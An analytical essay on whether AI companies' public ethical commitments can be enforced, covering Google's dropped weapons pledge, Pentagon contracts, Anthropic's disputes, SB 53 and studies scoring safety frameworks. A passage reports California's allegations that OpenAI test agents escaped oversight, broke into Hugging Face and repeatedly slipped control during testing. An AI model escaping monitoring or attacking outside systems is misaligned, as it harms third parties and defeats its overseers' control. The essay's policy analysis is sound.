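Critics of the change included Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, called it a broken promise. A letter from Senator Markey's office complained of vague language. Turner's answer to the argument about democracy is more useful because it accepts, for the sake of argument, that democratic armies need good AI. Google could still supply AI for the uses it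 thinks right and exclude the others by contract.

Hassabis defended the change in an Axios interview, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025): "Our values and our intent has not changed." He added that benefits had to substantially outweigh the risks of harm. The 2018 text partly supports his claim of continuity, since it also weighed benefits against risks, but it ruled out weapons whatever the balance. Outsiders could check compliance with that rule by finding out whether Google had built a weapon, whereas they have no way to check whether Google honestly believes a weapon's benefits outweigh its risks.

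### What Google has done since

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini. The next month, DeepMind's vice-president for global affairs, Tom Lue, told staff that Google was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot. Google signed an amended contract for classified work on 27 April 2026. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and that the news broke hours after employees published their open letter against such a deal.

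Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google as saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a spokesperson also repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

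The contract contains a similar sentence, but Turner points out that it uses "should not", which doesn't bind the Pentagon. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarises the interview in Chinese. If Kirsch is right, the word "appropriate" has remained since 2018, but the Pentagon now decides what it means.

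Google now tells critics that it reviews every public-sector contract in the same way, including against its AI principles. These reviews can have an effect, since Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But a contract that allows any lawful use needs only one review, at signing, so if an officer later uses Gemini to choose targets, there is no new contract to review.

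Staff had much less influence than in 2018, when protests ended Google's part in Project Maven. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's leadership "dug in its heels" this time. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June. Turner left the same month. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, left in October and told the BBC that she was in principle barred for life from criticising Google.

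Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August. Like Hassabis, he had signed a personal pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon deal.

### Two of Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The company's board had to approve any change, which gave the policy more protection than Google's list had, but the board is still part of the company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

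That is a serious argument against pausing alone but a weaker excuse for withdrawing the promise, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and readers could assume it had taken them into account. Anyone who had defended the company because of that promise had no remedy when Anthropic withdrew it.

In the same month, Anthropic kept to another limit. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, the government declared it a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers.

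Anthropic challenged the supply chain risk designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

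The Pentagon couldn't remove Anthropic's limits on its own, but it could stop buying from the company and discourage others from doing business with it. A supplier should therefore work out whether it can afford to lose the customer before it puts an ethical limit into a contract. The Washington ruling also creates a problem for any company that wants to build such a limit into its model, because the court accepted the possibility of a company doing this as a security risk.

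### Statements to the public

In the United States, a regulator can act against a business that misleads the public, even if the misleading statement isn't part of a contract. It can sometimes also stop a business from withdrawing a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, had promised customers not to rent out their personal information. It later changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as unfair, and in a 2004 settlement Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data. Customers had relied on the old promise when they handed over their details, so Gateway couldn't change the terms for those details on its own.

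Google's withdrawal was different because nobody had given it anything in exchange for the pledge on weapons. Deception law also mainly concerns the gap between what a company says and what it does, and an openly withdrawn pledge leaves no such gap. A company is probably safer legally dropping a principle than leaving it on its website and ignoring it.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, is a much larger test. It concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. In the California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state relies directly on what OpenAI had said about its safeguards:

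- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.
- It said its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure test environments.
- According to the state, these statements misled customers and the public, and OpenAI also broke its own internal policies.

The state alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes these allegations. The company says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

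The complaint cites two laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the unfair competition law, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that a particular person relied on a misleading statement, whereas a private claimant must have lost money or property. The public nuisance claim concerns the danger itself and doesn't depend on any promise, so California could win without a ruling on OpenAI's statements.

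The suit also shows how hard inspection can be. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A researcher or customer, who cannot issue subpoenas, would probably get less.

### Statements to investors

Investors can sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares, but general ethical language is a poor basis for a claim. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, publicly promoted the company's code of conduct, then resigned in 2010 after breaking it. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't guarantee that everyone obeys it.

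A company takes more legal risk when it makes a specific claim about its current practice than when it states a general aim. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced a $225,000 penalty against Delphia, an investment adviser that had falsely said it used clients' data in an AI system to choose investments. By the same reasoning, a company would be hard to sue over "we aim to develop AI responsibly," but "an outside team tests every model before release" could be costly if it were false.

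US law thus gives companies a reason to write principles that nobody can test. A reader of a company's annual report can therefore skip the aspirations and look for statements about what the company did last year.

### Contracts and statutes

The most direct way for a customer to make a principle binding is to put it in a contract that uses "must" rather than "should". But a contract protects its parties much better than it protects anyone else. If the Pentagon misused Gemini for surveillance, the people it watched would have no contract with Google and, since the work is classified, might never learn of it.

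Statutes can protect people who have no contract with a company. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

Such a case might depend on how the company worded its own framework, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and said it had complied with the law.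 A company that writes its own rule can benefit from unclear wording, unless a court reads ambiguities against it.

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | Can the company end the duty by changing its text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Regulators, and some customers | A misleading or unfair practice | For the future, but not always for data it already holds |
| Securities law | Regulators, and investors who lost money | A false statement that matters to investors | For future statements |
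| Contract | The other party | A broken term | Only if the other party agrees |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | A departure from the published framework | Yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days |

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but allows the developer to weaken it. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to explain the change to its policy on pausing, which it did anyway.

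### Scoring companies against their promises

Even when nobody can sue over a broken commitment, researchers can still assess whether companies keep it. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide for each commitment.

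The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public has no evidence that the company kept its promise, though the company may have excellent security that it hasn't disclosed. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

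A company can also keep a promise that requires very little of it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assesses the promises themselves, comparing 12 companies' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already present in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Much of the shortfall therefore doesn't come from a lack of known methods.

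These scores matter more now that a law can hold developers to their frameworks. A developer could fully comply with a framework that scored 8% and still manage its risks badly, so a buyer or regulator should check the framework's content before checking whether the company follows it.

### Do binding promises deter companies from making any?

One objection to enforcement is that companies will stop making promises if they can be sued over them. The judges in the Hewlett-Packard case had a related concern, that merely adopting a code would make a company liable for every breach of it. Unenforceable promises also have some value. Google's 2018 principles led its reviewers to block products, and Google might never have published them if a court could have enforced them.

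Google and Anthropic both weakened promises that hardly anyone could have enforced, so fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain either change. Competition, which both companies mentioned, is a better explanation, and keeping promises unenforceable wouldn't have removed that pressure. The White House commitments were also voluntary, and many of the 16 companies that made them showed little evidence of keeping them.

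The objection is strongest against penalties for falling short of vague or ambitious aims, which would mostly lead companies to keep quiet. It is weak against penalties for false statements of fact, since the public loses little if a company stops claiming to run tests that it doesn't run. A legislature can also stop companies from staying silent by requiring them to publish a policy, as SB 53 does, but then it has to set minimum contents, or companies will publish as little as they can.

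A company could also make withdrawal slow and visible instead of impossible. Turner proposed something close to this inside Google, in a 25-page framework for reviewing contracts. A seven-member body would advise on each contract and could delay it for up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that they had. They could also dissolve it after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches it had found. Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict.

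A public version for a list of excluded uses might read:

The company attaches the list to every contract for its AI models, as terms the customer must obey. It may remove an item only after publishing the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons, and waiting 90 days. Contracts signed before the removal keep the old list. Once a year, an outside auditor with the necessary security clearance checks all contracts against the list and publishes the number of breaches.

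Under this clause, Google could still have removed its ban on weapons and signed the Pentagon contract the following year. But it would have had to announce the removal in its February 2025 post, and employees and customers would have had until May to object.
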